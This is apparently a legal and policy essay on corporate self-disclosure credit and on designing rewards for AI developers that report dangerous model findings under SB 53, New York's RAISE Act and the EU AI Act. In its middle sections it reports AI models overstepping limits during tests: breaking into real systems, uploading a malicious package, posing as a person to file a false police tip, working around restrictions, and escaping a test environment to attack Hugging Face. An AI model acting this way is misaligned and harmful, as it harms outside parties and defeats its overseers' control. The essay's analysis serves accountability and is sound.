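A DPA is supposed to deter further misconduct by threatening the company with trial if it misbehaves. If companies can offend again and get another agreement, they have less reason to take the threat seriously. Coffee cites Pfizer, which received a new DPA before the probation period of its last one expired, and says Merck and GlaxoSmithKline have also signed several.

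In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had settled with it before. The department then adopted a policy disfavoring successive agreements with the same company. Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low* calls this policy too weak and argues that prosecutors should offer companies a choice between a guilty plea and a trial. The group counted 17 leniency agreements in 2024, or 18% of corporate criminal enforcement actions.

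Boeing is a good example of the problem. Prosecutors declared that the company had breached its deferred prosecution agreement, but it still received a non-prosecution agreement and avoided a conviction.

However, a second offense doesn't prove that a company ignored the threat. Suppose that each group of 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of producing a prosecuted crime in any decade. A company with 1,000 employees would almost never offend twice, while an equally law-abiding company with 200,000 would average two prosecuted crimes a decade. Prosecutors therefore need to know whether the same managers or the same weak controls were responsible both times.

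Guilty pleas are also more common than one would expect from the famous DPAs. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counts 248 guilty pleas among 331 negotiated resolutions from 2022 to 2025. Every resolution in that period with at least $1 billion in criminal penalties and forfeiture included a guilty plea. But many convicted companies are small. Laufer reports that small private businesses made up more than 95% of convicted companies in the 1990s.

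Prosecutors can refuse credit to repeat offenders without withdrawing it from everyone else, and the CEP already counts some earlier cases against a company. Coffee opposes abolishing DPAs because he fears that small teams of prosecutors would then avoid the largest cases or settle them cheaply.

### Where Arlen agrees with the critics

Arlen, whose work underlies much of the case for credit, shares the critics' distrust of compliance programs that exist only on paper and of confessions that have no consequences for the company. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023) argue in *Battle for Our Souls* that companies must expect no profit from crime and that individual wrongdoers must face a substantial risk of conviction.

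Arlen disagrees with the critics' conclusion. The government often can't convict individuals without evidence that only their employer has, so it has to give the employer a reason to find the evidence and hand it over. If prosecutors stopped rewarding companies for this, shareholders might pay more, but guilty employees would be less likely to be convicted. Arlen therefore sees much lighter penalties for companies that confess as part of deterrence, provided that companies that stay silent face far heavier ones.

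### Turning employers against employees

Hasnas (2022) argues in *The Forlorn Hope* that to avoid an indictment, companies have to watch their employees, report them and help to convict them. Arlen and Coffee both want companies to do this, but Hasnas objects that employees who feel watched stop trusting the company and become less willing to police themselves.

Hasnas contrasts this approach with "integrity-based" programs, which try to reduce misconduct by treating employees fairly and building shared values. He cites a 1999 study of 10,000 employees in six industries, in which companies with values-based programs had less reported misconduct, and their employees were more likely to seek advice and report violations. He would abolish corporate criminal liability and rely on civil claims, regulators and companies' concern for their reputations.

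If he is right, credit could weaken the detection it is meant to reward. Harrow's auditor had to sample invoices partly because nobody who suspected the consultant had spoken up. A clerk may be even less likely to speak up if she thinks the company's lawyers are gathering evidence against her.

But the study doesn't show that companies must choose between values and monitoring. Companies with a good culture may find it easier to run a values-based program. The Sentencing Guidelines also require a company to promote a culture of obeying the law and to protect people who report concerns. Arlen and Kornhauser agree with Hasnas that employees care about being ethical and that employers influence whether they act on that concern. But they argue that a company won't reliably encourage ethical behavior while it can profit from misconduct.

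Coffee would go further and make the conflict worse on purpose. He wants a company and its senior managers each to fear that the other will confess first, as members of a cartel do. That might work well against executives hiding a fraud together, but it would do little to encourage a junior employee to admit a mistake.

### What happened to enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Both sides assume that a company that stays silent runs a serious risk. That has become less true for foreign bribery in the United States. On February 10, 2025, President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days and ordered a review of existing cases. According to Paul, Weiss, prosecutors then dropped about half of their open investigations under the act and ended at least four DPAs early. Enforcement resumed that June under narrower guidelines, which favor cases involving cartels, harm to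 American competitors or threats to key infrastructure.

The table combines Gibson Dunn's counts with figures from WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review*, ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review* and JD Supra's *DOJ Fraud Section 2025 Year-in-Review*.

| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public corporate criminal resolutions | 83 in 2023, 104 in 2024 | 74 |
| Money recovered in them | About $8.5 billion in 2024 | $4.4 billion |
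| Justice Department foreign bribery actions, including those against individuals | More than 40 a year on average, 2017 to 2020 | 7 |
| Fraud Section corporate actions | 13 in 2024 | 15 |
| Fraud Section prosecutors | About 150 at the end of 2024 | More than 200 |

Corporate enforcement therefore shrank but did not collapse, and shifted toward health care fraud and national security. JD Supra's *DOJ's Fraud Section Results for 2025 Signal Increased Enforcement Risk* reports that penalties in the Fraud Section's corporate cases, excluding Boeing's, were more than 80% below the next lowest total in five years. The overall counts also depend on what lawyers include. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* found only 34 resolutions in 2025.

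Public Citizen's figures are broader, because they include civil lawsuits and regulators' investigations. Public Citizen's *Corporate Crime Enforcement Plummets in Trump’s First Year, Rewards Top Donors* reports that by January 2026 the administration had canceled or halted 159 actions against 166 corporations, and that at least 18 of those companies had avoided a total of $3.1 billion in penalties. Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (2026) found that 55 of the companies had ties to the administration, such as donations or former staff. The ties don't prove favoritism, and Axios' *Dozens of companies get a pass from Trump administration, study finds* (2025) notes that an open investigation doesn't mean a company broke the law and that paused cases can restart. But a board that believed connections mattered might choose to hire a lobbyist instead of disclosing an offense.

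Senator Murphy's office has called eight of the abandoned cases "corporate pardons," although none involved formal clemency. In March 2025, Trump did pardon the company that owns the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. A judge had fined the company $100 million two months earlier for failing to maintain controls against money laundering.

Enforcement remained mixed in 2026. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that in the second quarter the Justice Department focused mainly on individuals in bribery cases, while the SEC kept closing old investigations without action. Early in the third quarter, prosecutors announced a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with Scoular, an agricultural supply company, over foreign bribery. They are also pursuing a rare bribery indictment of a company against SGO, the parent of the voting-machine maker Smartmatic. SGO is contesting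 the charges.

It is too early to know how companies have responded. Six resolutions in 2025 cited voluntary disclosure, but Gibson Dunn thinks those companies almost certainly came forward under the previous administration.

### Why a fixed reward loses its force

A declination costs Harrow $4 million whatever the chance of getting caught, but the expected cost of staying silent falls as that chance falls. The table leaves out civil claims and covers only the case where Harrow has already found the bribe.

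| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cost of a declination | Penalty for silence needed to make disclosure worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% × $14m = $4.2m | $4m | $13.3m |
| 15% | 15% × $14m = $2.1m | $4m | $26.7m |
| 5% | 5% × $14m = $0.7m | $4m | $80m |

If the chance of discovery halves from 30% to 15%, Harrow stops disclosing even though the policy hasn't changed. Prosecutors can't fix this with a bigger discount on the fine, because a declination already removes all of it. To make disclosure worthwhile again, they would have to let Harrow keep almost half of its profit from the bribe, which would prove the critics right. Otherwise the government has to catch more companies or impose heavier penalties on those that stay silent, and it is doing the reverse by ending DPAs early.

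However, the relevant chance of discovery is the one over several years. Prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring a federal charge, so a company that stays silent under one administration may be prosecuted under the next. Whistleblowers and foreign prosecutors may also expose it in the meantime. A cautious board might therefore still assume a 30% chance of discovery, but a manager who expects to leave in two years may not.

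## AI findings that are dangerous but not criminal

Prosecutors can decline to bring a case only if they could have brought it. Harrow's bribe was a crime, so a promise not to charge the company is worth millions of dollars. If an AI developer's test shows that its new model could help someone make a chemical weapon, the developer has probably broken no law, so prosecutors have no charge to give up. The result may still delay the model's release, require expensive safeguards and leave a document that could hurt the developer in court.

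The table sorts five findings that a developer might make about itself, under US law.

| Finding | Is it an offense? | Whom the developer must tell | Credit for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee exported restricted chips without a license | Yes, if the employee acted willfully | Generally nobody | Declination, and a lower civil penalty |
| A model broke into an outside system | Only if a person had the required intent | Often nobody, unless the harm was severe | None, unless there was a crime |
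| A model could help make a weapon | No | In California, the public, when a large developer releases the model | None |
| The company knowingly lied about a model's safety | Possibly fraud, and a civil violation in California | Generally nobody, though investors may be owed a correction | Declination for the fraud, but no set discount on the civil penalty |
| The company missed a deadline for reporting an incident | Usually only a civil violation | The agency that should have received the report | No set discount |

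### Ordinary crimes at an AI company

Suppose an AI developer's employee ships restricted AI chips to a customer in China and falsifies the destination. Willfully violating export controls is a federal crime, and the law attributes the employee's intent to the developer in the usual way. The developer can report the violation to the Justice Department's National Security Division and hope for a declination, as Bosch did. The Commerce Department also reduces its civil penalties for companies that report their own violations.

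Lying about safety can also be a crime. If a developer tells investors that a model gives no useful help with weapons when its own tests showed the opposite, prosecutors might charge the developer with fraud, and the developer could seek a declination by confessing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) adds a civil penalty. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

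The exemption can favor a developer that didn't test. A developer that has the bad result knows that its reassurance is false, while one that never ran the test can honestly say it has seen no evidence of danger and may be able to defend that statement as reasonable.

### When a model's act would be a crime for a person

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one version, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package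 to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

In October, Anthropic published a wider report on unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company called the impact minimal, but said that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The best-known case began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used it to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) describes how the model posed as a person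 who might have information.

Anthropic told the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that their cases involve real victims and grieving families. The criticism was fair, since a false lead can waste detectives' time whether or not anyone meant to send it. But it also brought Anthropic bad publicity for an incident that the police might never have traced to the company, because they had marked the tip as spam.

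Under Pennsylvania law, a person commits a misdemeanor by pretending to give the police information about an offense while knowing that they have none. Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization is a federal crime. Claude did things that fit both descriptions, but prosecutors can't charge a model because it isn't a legal person. They also can't easily treat its "intent" as Anthropic's, because respondeat superior covers employees and other agents, and in law an agent is a person or an organization, not software.

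Prosecutors would therefore look for a person with the required state of mind. An engineer who told a model to break into a real company's server would clearly have it, as would a manager who knew a hacking test was running against real websites and let it continue. Staff who believed the test environment was offline didn't intend to access anyone's computer, and carelessness about the network settings isn't enough for the federal hacking offense. If nobody at the developer had the required intent, there is no crime to attribute to the company.

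The same act could look quite different if repeated. Once a developer knows that a set of tests reaches the open internet, an engineer who runs them again without fixing the connection can't claim to have thought it was a simulation. Coors likewise couldn't claim ignorance once it knew about its ethanol emissions.

In Anthropic's own analysis of the hacking incidents, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 wasn't in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, despite acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The company also found that the models never strayed from the exercises it had given them, never tried to hide their actions, and sometimes tried to stop. These findings don't settle whether anyone committed a crime, but they make it harder for Anthropic to say later that it couldn't have foreseen a similar attack.

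**Whom must the developer tell?** SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident," which means one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

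A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human." The legislature thus avoided the problem of a model's intent by asking how the law would treat a person who did the same thing.

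But the thresholds are so high that few incidents meet them. The Philadelphia tip injured nobody, and the model deceived the police, not Anthropic, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report. Federal prosecutors also had no reason to offer credit for one, because a false tip to city police is at most a state offense.

In a much more serious incident in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply to this incident either, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after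 its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law.

### When a test finds a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability finding is further from criminal law, because nothing has happened yet. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, was published in September 2026. It treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for helping with known types of chemical or biological weapons, though not with novel ones. Federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or knowingly help someone else do so. A company does neither by building a general-purpose model that might help a stranger and adding safeguards to stop it.

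A test result like this isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, however alarming it is. But when large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, release a new frontier model, the law requires them to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

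The developer can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous. But the law requires the developer to keep the unredacted version for five years, so a record should exist if someone later sues.

A developer that finds a danger in its model has to pay for safeguards and tell the public about the danger, and it gets no reduced penalty in return. A less thorough competitor that finds nothing can publish a more reassuring summary and release its model sooner.

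**Securities law** can require a disclosure that AI safety law doesn't. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which the company can meet through observed or expected acceleration. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. That statement doesn't describe a crime or a critical safety incident. But under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a registration statement that leaves out a material fact, without proving that the omission was deliberate.

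An AI developer that warns investors about a dangerous finding also reduces its liability to them, because shareholders who read the warning before buying will find it hard to argue later that the developer hid the danger. The warning doesn't protect the developer against claims from people its model harms, and its timing depends on when the developer sells shares, not on when it discovers the danger. A private developer with no plans to sell shares to the public can stay silent for much longer.

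### Reporting laws in California, New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect a year after it, on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

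The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signatories also agree to send the office a report on a model's risks before releasing it in Europe, so the office should learn of a dangerous test result even without an incident.

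| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or having reason to believe so | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
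| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from public records requests | Confidential channel for summaries of internal risks | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Set discount for self-reporting | None | None apparent | None for general-purpose model developers |

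A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, but only $1 million per violation in California. The California legislature cut that maximum from $10 million in the original bill. California's penalties also apply only to large developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to report incidents. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

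All the reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so they may never begin if it doesn't review its models' records. New York's test is slightly stricter because a developer can't wait for certainty once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but it still has to learn those facts. Anthropic learned about its models' internet access by searching 481 million transcripts, and no reporting deadline required that search.

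SB 53 can also discourage ambitious promises. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, and it can owe up to $1 million if it doesn't follow that framework. A company that promises monthly tests but runs them every two months has broken the law, even though it tests six times as often as a company that complies by promising and running one test a year.

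Suppose a developer realizes on day 40 that it should have reported an incident by day 15. If it reports now, it admits the violation and could owe $1 million. If there is a 20% chance that the state would otherwise find out, Kaplow and Shavell's model implies that the state would have to cut the penalty by at least 80% to persuade the developer to report.

SB 53 doesn't promise a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own violation. The penalty depends on "the severity of the violation," and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. He could choose to be lenient with a developer that reports itself, but the developer couldn't count on that. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the New York law doesn't mention a reduction either. When national authorities in the EU fine most businesses under the AI Act, they must consider whether the business reported the violation itself. The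 article on general-purpose model developers doesn't require the Commission to consider this, although it must take account of commitments a developer has made under the code of practice.

Confidentiality removes some of the risk of reporting. A journalist or a competitor can't get a California incident report through a public records request. But the state may pass reports to other agencies and to the federal government, and New York's regulator may pass them to the attorney general. SB 53 doesn't prevent officials from using a report against the developer that filed it, or stop a claimant from demanding the underlying test results in a lawsuit. A state report generally won't earn credit from federal prosecutors, either. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that the act, as first passed, gave private individuals no right to sue under it.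 People harmed by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

**Federal preemption.** As of early December 2026, federal law hadn't displaced either state act. An executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, but an order can't repeal a state statute. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, though the new Congress might agree on a national standard. Both states would let developers follow an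 equivalent federal reporting rule if officials approved one.

### How a test result can prove foreseeability

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. A test result is excellent evidence of both, because it can show what the developer knew its model could do, when it learned this, and which safeguards it considered too expensive.

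Carmakers have long faced the problem that their own safety tests can be used against them in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the court thought that a jury could find the company had consciously disregarded people's safety by selling the car anyway. Ford deserved to lose because it knew of the danger and didn't fix it. But without the tests, the victims would have found it harder to prove what Ford knew.

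California made a similar argument on November 16, 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. It cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, and signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

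These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards. But the state put the figure of 80 in the introduction to its lawsuit, which shows how a count that a company gives investigators without an agreement on credit can be used against the company. The state seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation, which would come to $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations. The total could be much larger, because California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation.

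The lawsuit rests on more than what OpenAI knew. The state also accuses the company of monitoring its agents badly and stonewalling investigators, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which KQED reports had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. A developer therefore can't rely on ignorance when its model attacks someone who is likely to notice. It has more to gain from not knowing whether a model could help make a weapon, since outsiders may not find out until somebody tries to make one.

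A simplified example shows how this can discourage testing. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to an accident that does $500 million of harm. The victims have a 20% chance of winning damages if the developer never tested for the danger, and a 70% chance if it tested, found the danger and released the model unchanged. If it found the danger and spent $500,000 on safeguards that halve the risk of an accident, they have a 50% chance, because they can still argue that the developer knew about the danger and should have done more. These figures leave out the cost of the test.

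| Developer's choice | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never test | $5m | 20% × $5m = $1m |
| Test and release the model unchanged | $5m | 70% × $5m = $3.5m |
| Test and add safeguards | $2.5m | 50% × $2.5m + $0.5m = $1.75m |

The safeguards cost $500,000 and spare the public $2.5 million of expected harm, but the developer would still have been $750,000 better off if it had never tested. Liability law works well once the developer has the result, because adding safeguards costs much less than releasing the model unchanged, but it works poorly when the developer is deciding whether to run the test.

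Courts could change that decision by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself. In the example, testing becomes the cheaper choice once victims of an untested model have more than a 35% chance of winning. Odds that high may already be realistic for well-known dangers such as biological weapons, which every leading developer says it tests for and which SB 53 requires large developers to address in their frameworks. They are less realistic for a danger nobody has thought to look for, because a claimant would have to persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have invented the test.

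## How credit for disclosing AI dangers could be designed

A developer can be better off not testing its model, because people the model injures can use a bad result as evidence against the developer. Lawmakers could offset this by protecting developers that test for a danger, report it and fix it. Regulators in aviation, health care, cybersecurity and the chemical industry already protect people who report dangers, even when nobody has committed a crime.

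### How other industries reward reports of danger

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report anything that seemed unsafe.

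Pilots can report safety problems, including their own violations, to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. If a pilot reports a violation within 10 days, the FAA won't fine them or suspend their license for it, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or incompetence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, though nobody can count the crashes they have prevented. Under a similar program for airlines, an airline that promptly reports its own inadvertent violation and carries out a fix that the FAA accepts normally gets a letter instead of a fine.

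A 2005 federal law gives hospitals a different kind of protection. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organization, an expert body that studies errors across many hospitals. Patients' lawyers and regulators normally can't obtain that analysis. They can still use medical records and any reports that other laws require, and a judge can release the analysis if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't available elsewhere. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organization and that nearly all of those found it valuable. The survey measured hospitals' opinions, so it doesn't show whether fewer patients were hurt.

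The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share threat information with the government and one another, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the protections, which include limits on liability for sharing, an exemption from public records requests and a guarantee that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* adds that the act restricts regulators' use of the information. But the act protects only the sharing, so customers whose data a hacker stole can still sue over the breach.

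As of early December 2026, the cyber threat-sharing law was due to expire on December 11. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. Companies can't rely on protection that may soon lapse, and AI developers would face the same problem under a temporary law.

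The closest precedent for a dangerous capability finding comes from the chemical industry. American companies must tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk, even if they have used the chemical legally. By 1991 many companies had old studies that they had never submitted. The maximum penalty was $25,000 a day, so a study 10 years overdue could in theory cost a company about $91 million.

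The EPA offered fixed penalties to companies that agreed to search their files: $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for most others, up to $1 million per company. It received more than 10,000 studies and collected about $22 million from 89 companies. The cap encouraged thorough searches, because a company that submitted 167 of the $6,000 studies reached it and could submit more at no extra charge. But the program covered only studies that companies already had, so a company that had never studied its chemicals owed nothing and had no new reason to study them.

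### What legislators have proposed for AI

None of the main American proposals would give a developer much protection for finding and reporting a weapons capability.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers a much narrower problem. Under the text that Congress has posted, developers would be immune from civil liability for errors their AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, they would have to publish a description of the model and the specification for how it should behave. Particle's *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* reports that they would also have to update these documents within 30 days of identifying a significant failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

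The bill wouldn't help a developer whose model gave a stranger instructions for a weapon. It could even discourage testing, because a developer that found a failure and published it late would lose immunity, while one that never tested might keep its immunity. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*.

California's SB 813 originally offered much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a complete defense to injury claims, except claims of intentional misconduct, for any developer whose model had a certificate from an approved private body when the injury happened. This resembled a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball to protect developers from some lawsuits if they followed a private regulator's standards. The committee objected that immunity makes people less careful and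 forces victims to bear losses they didn't cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators replaced the defense with a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could rebut, and later dropped that too. The governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria for independent verifiers by January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues, the fact that a developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law doesn't keep the audit's findings from victims, so an audit that uncovers a danger could hurt the developer more than it helps.

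A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a confidential way to report critical safety incidents. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* reports that the bill would also exempt independent verifiers' reports from public records requests and give the verifiers, but apparently not the developers, broad immunity from lawsuits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines an incident much as California's SB 53 does, except that a loss of control counts even if no one is hurt. The bill would therefore probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but a test showing that a model could help make a weapon still wouldn't count. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both federal bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

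### Protecting outside researchers

Outside researchers face a different risk. A university team that tries to get weapons instructions out of a public model may be breaking the company's terms of service, and the company could close the team's accounts or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and disclose responsibly. Such a promise is voluntary, and each company decides how much it covers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking, but companies can still sue.

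Testing an AI model for dangers is sometimes itself a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers check whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse, which would otherwise be illegal to create.

None of this reduces a developer's own liability, but it makes skipping a test riskier, because outsiders might find the danger anyway. If a university lab published the finding first, victims could argue that the developer should have found it.

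### Choices in designing the credit

Lawmakers must first decide whether to reward testing, reporting or fixing. If they rewarded only testing, a developer could find a danger and release the model anyway. If they rewarded only reporting, developers that stumbled on a danger would get as much credit as those that searched for it. If they rewarded only fixing, a developer could fix a problem without telling anyone, and its competitors would go unwarned, as the TWA crew did. Lawmakers could require all three and offer more credit for dangers that a developer finds through planned tests, as the EPA's Audit Policy does for environmental violations.

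Lawmakers must also choose which legal consequences to limit. Waiving penalties takes nothing from victims, but few penalties apply to a capability finding. Capping damages would help developers more, but victims of the worst accidents would lose the most. Lawmakers could instead keep test results out of lawsuits, as the 2005 law does with hospitals' analyses. Victims could still use records of the model's conversations and any safety summary required by law, just as patients can use their medical records.

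**Who receives the report.** Pilots report to NASA partly because it can't punish them. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the official who received incident reports would also write the rules and license the verifiers. Developers might report more to a separate technical office. That office would need staff who could handle weapons information securely, and it should send other developers a version of each report without the dangerous details.

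Crimes and deliberate lies are easy to exclude from protection, but recklessness is harder. If recklessness means knowing about a danger and releasing the model anyway, only a developer that tested could be guilty of it, so the exclusion would again penalize developers for learning about dangers. It would be better to deny protection to any developer that leaves a known danger unfixed after a deadline or ignores an obvious reason to test.

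**How to check that a report is complete.** A developer might report a minor problem and leave out a serious one. Officials could ask about missing results if developers had to file their test plans in advance, much as companies must generally notify Texas before an environmental audit. An independent evaluator could also compare the report with the original records. A developer that withheld a result should lose all its protection.

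**How to treat staff.** The Justice Department gives companies credit for naming the employees responsible for a crime. Doing the same for safety reports would usually be a mistake, because the engineer who ran the test often knows the most about the danger. The 2005 law forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who report errors, and an AI law could make the same rule a condition of credit. The protection could still exclude anyone who hid or falsified a result.

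### Two designs for a weapons finding

Suppose a developer could discover by testing that its model helps people make a chemical weapon. As in the earlier example, the expected harm is $5 million, or $2.5 million with safeguards. Victims have a 20% chance of winning a lawsuit if the developer never tested, 50% if it tested and added safeguards, and 70% if it tested and changed nothing.

The first design is a penalty waiver, modeled on the FAA's program for airlines. If a developer promptly reports and fixes a danger, it pays no penalty for any related violation, and officials keep the report confidential. Victims can still use the test results in court.

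The second design, protected testing, includes the same waiver. The developer must also file its test plan in advance and add safeguards that an independent evaluator accepts. In return, victims can't use the test results or the report, and the court presumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the victims prove otherwise. Suppose this cuts their chance of winning from 50% to 10%.

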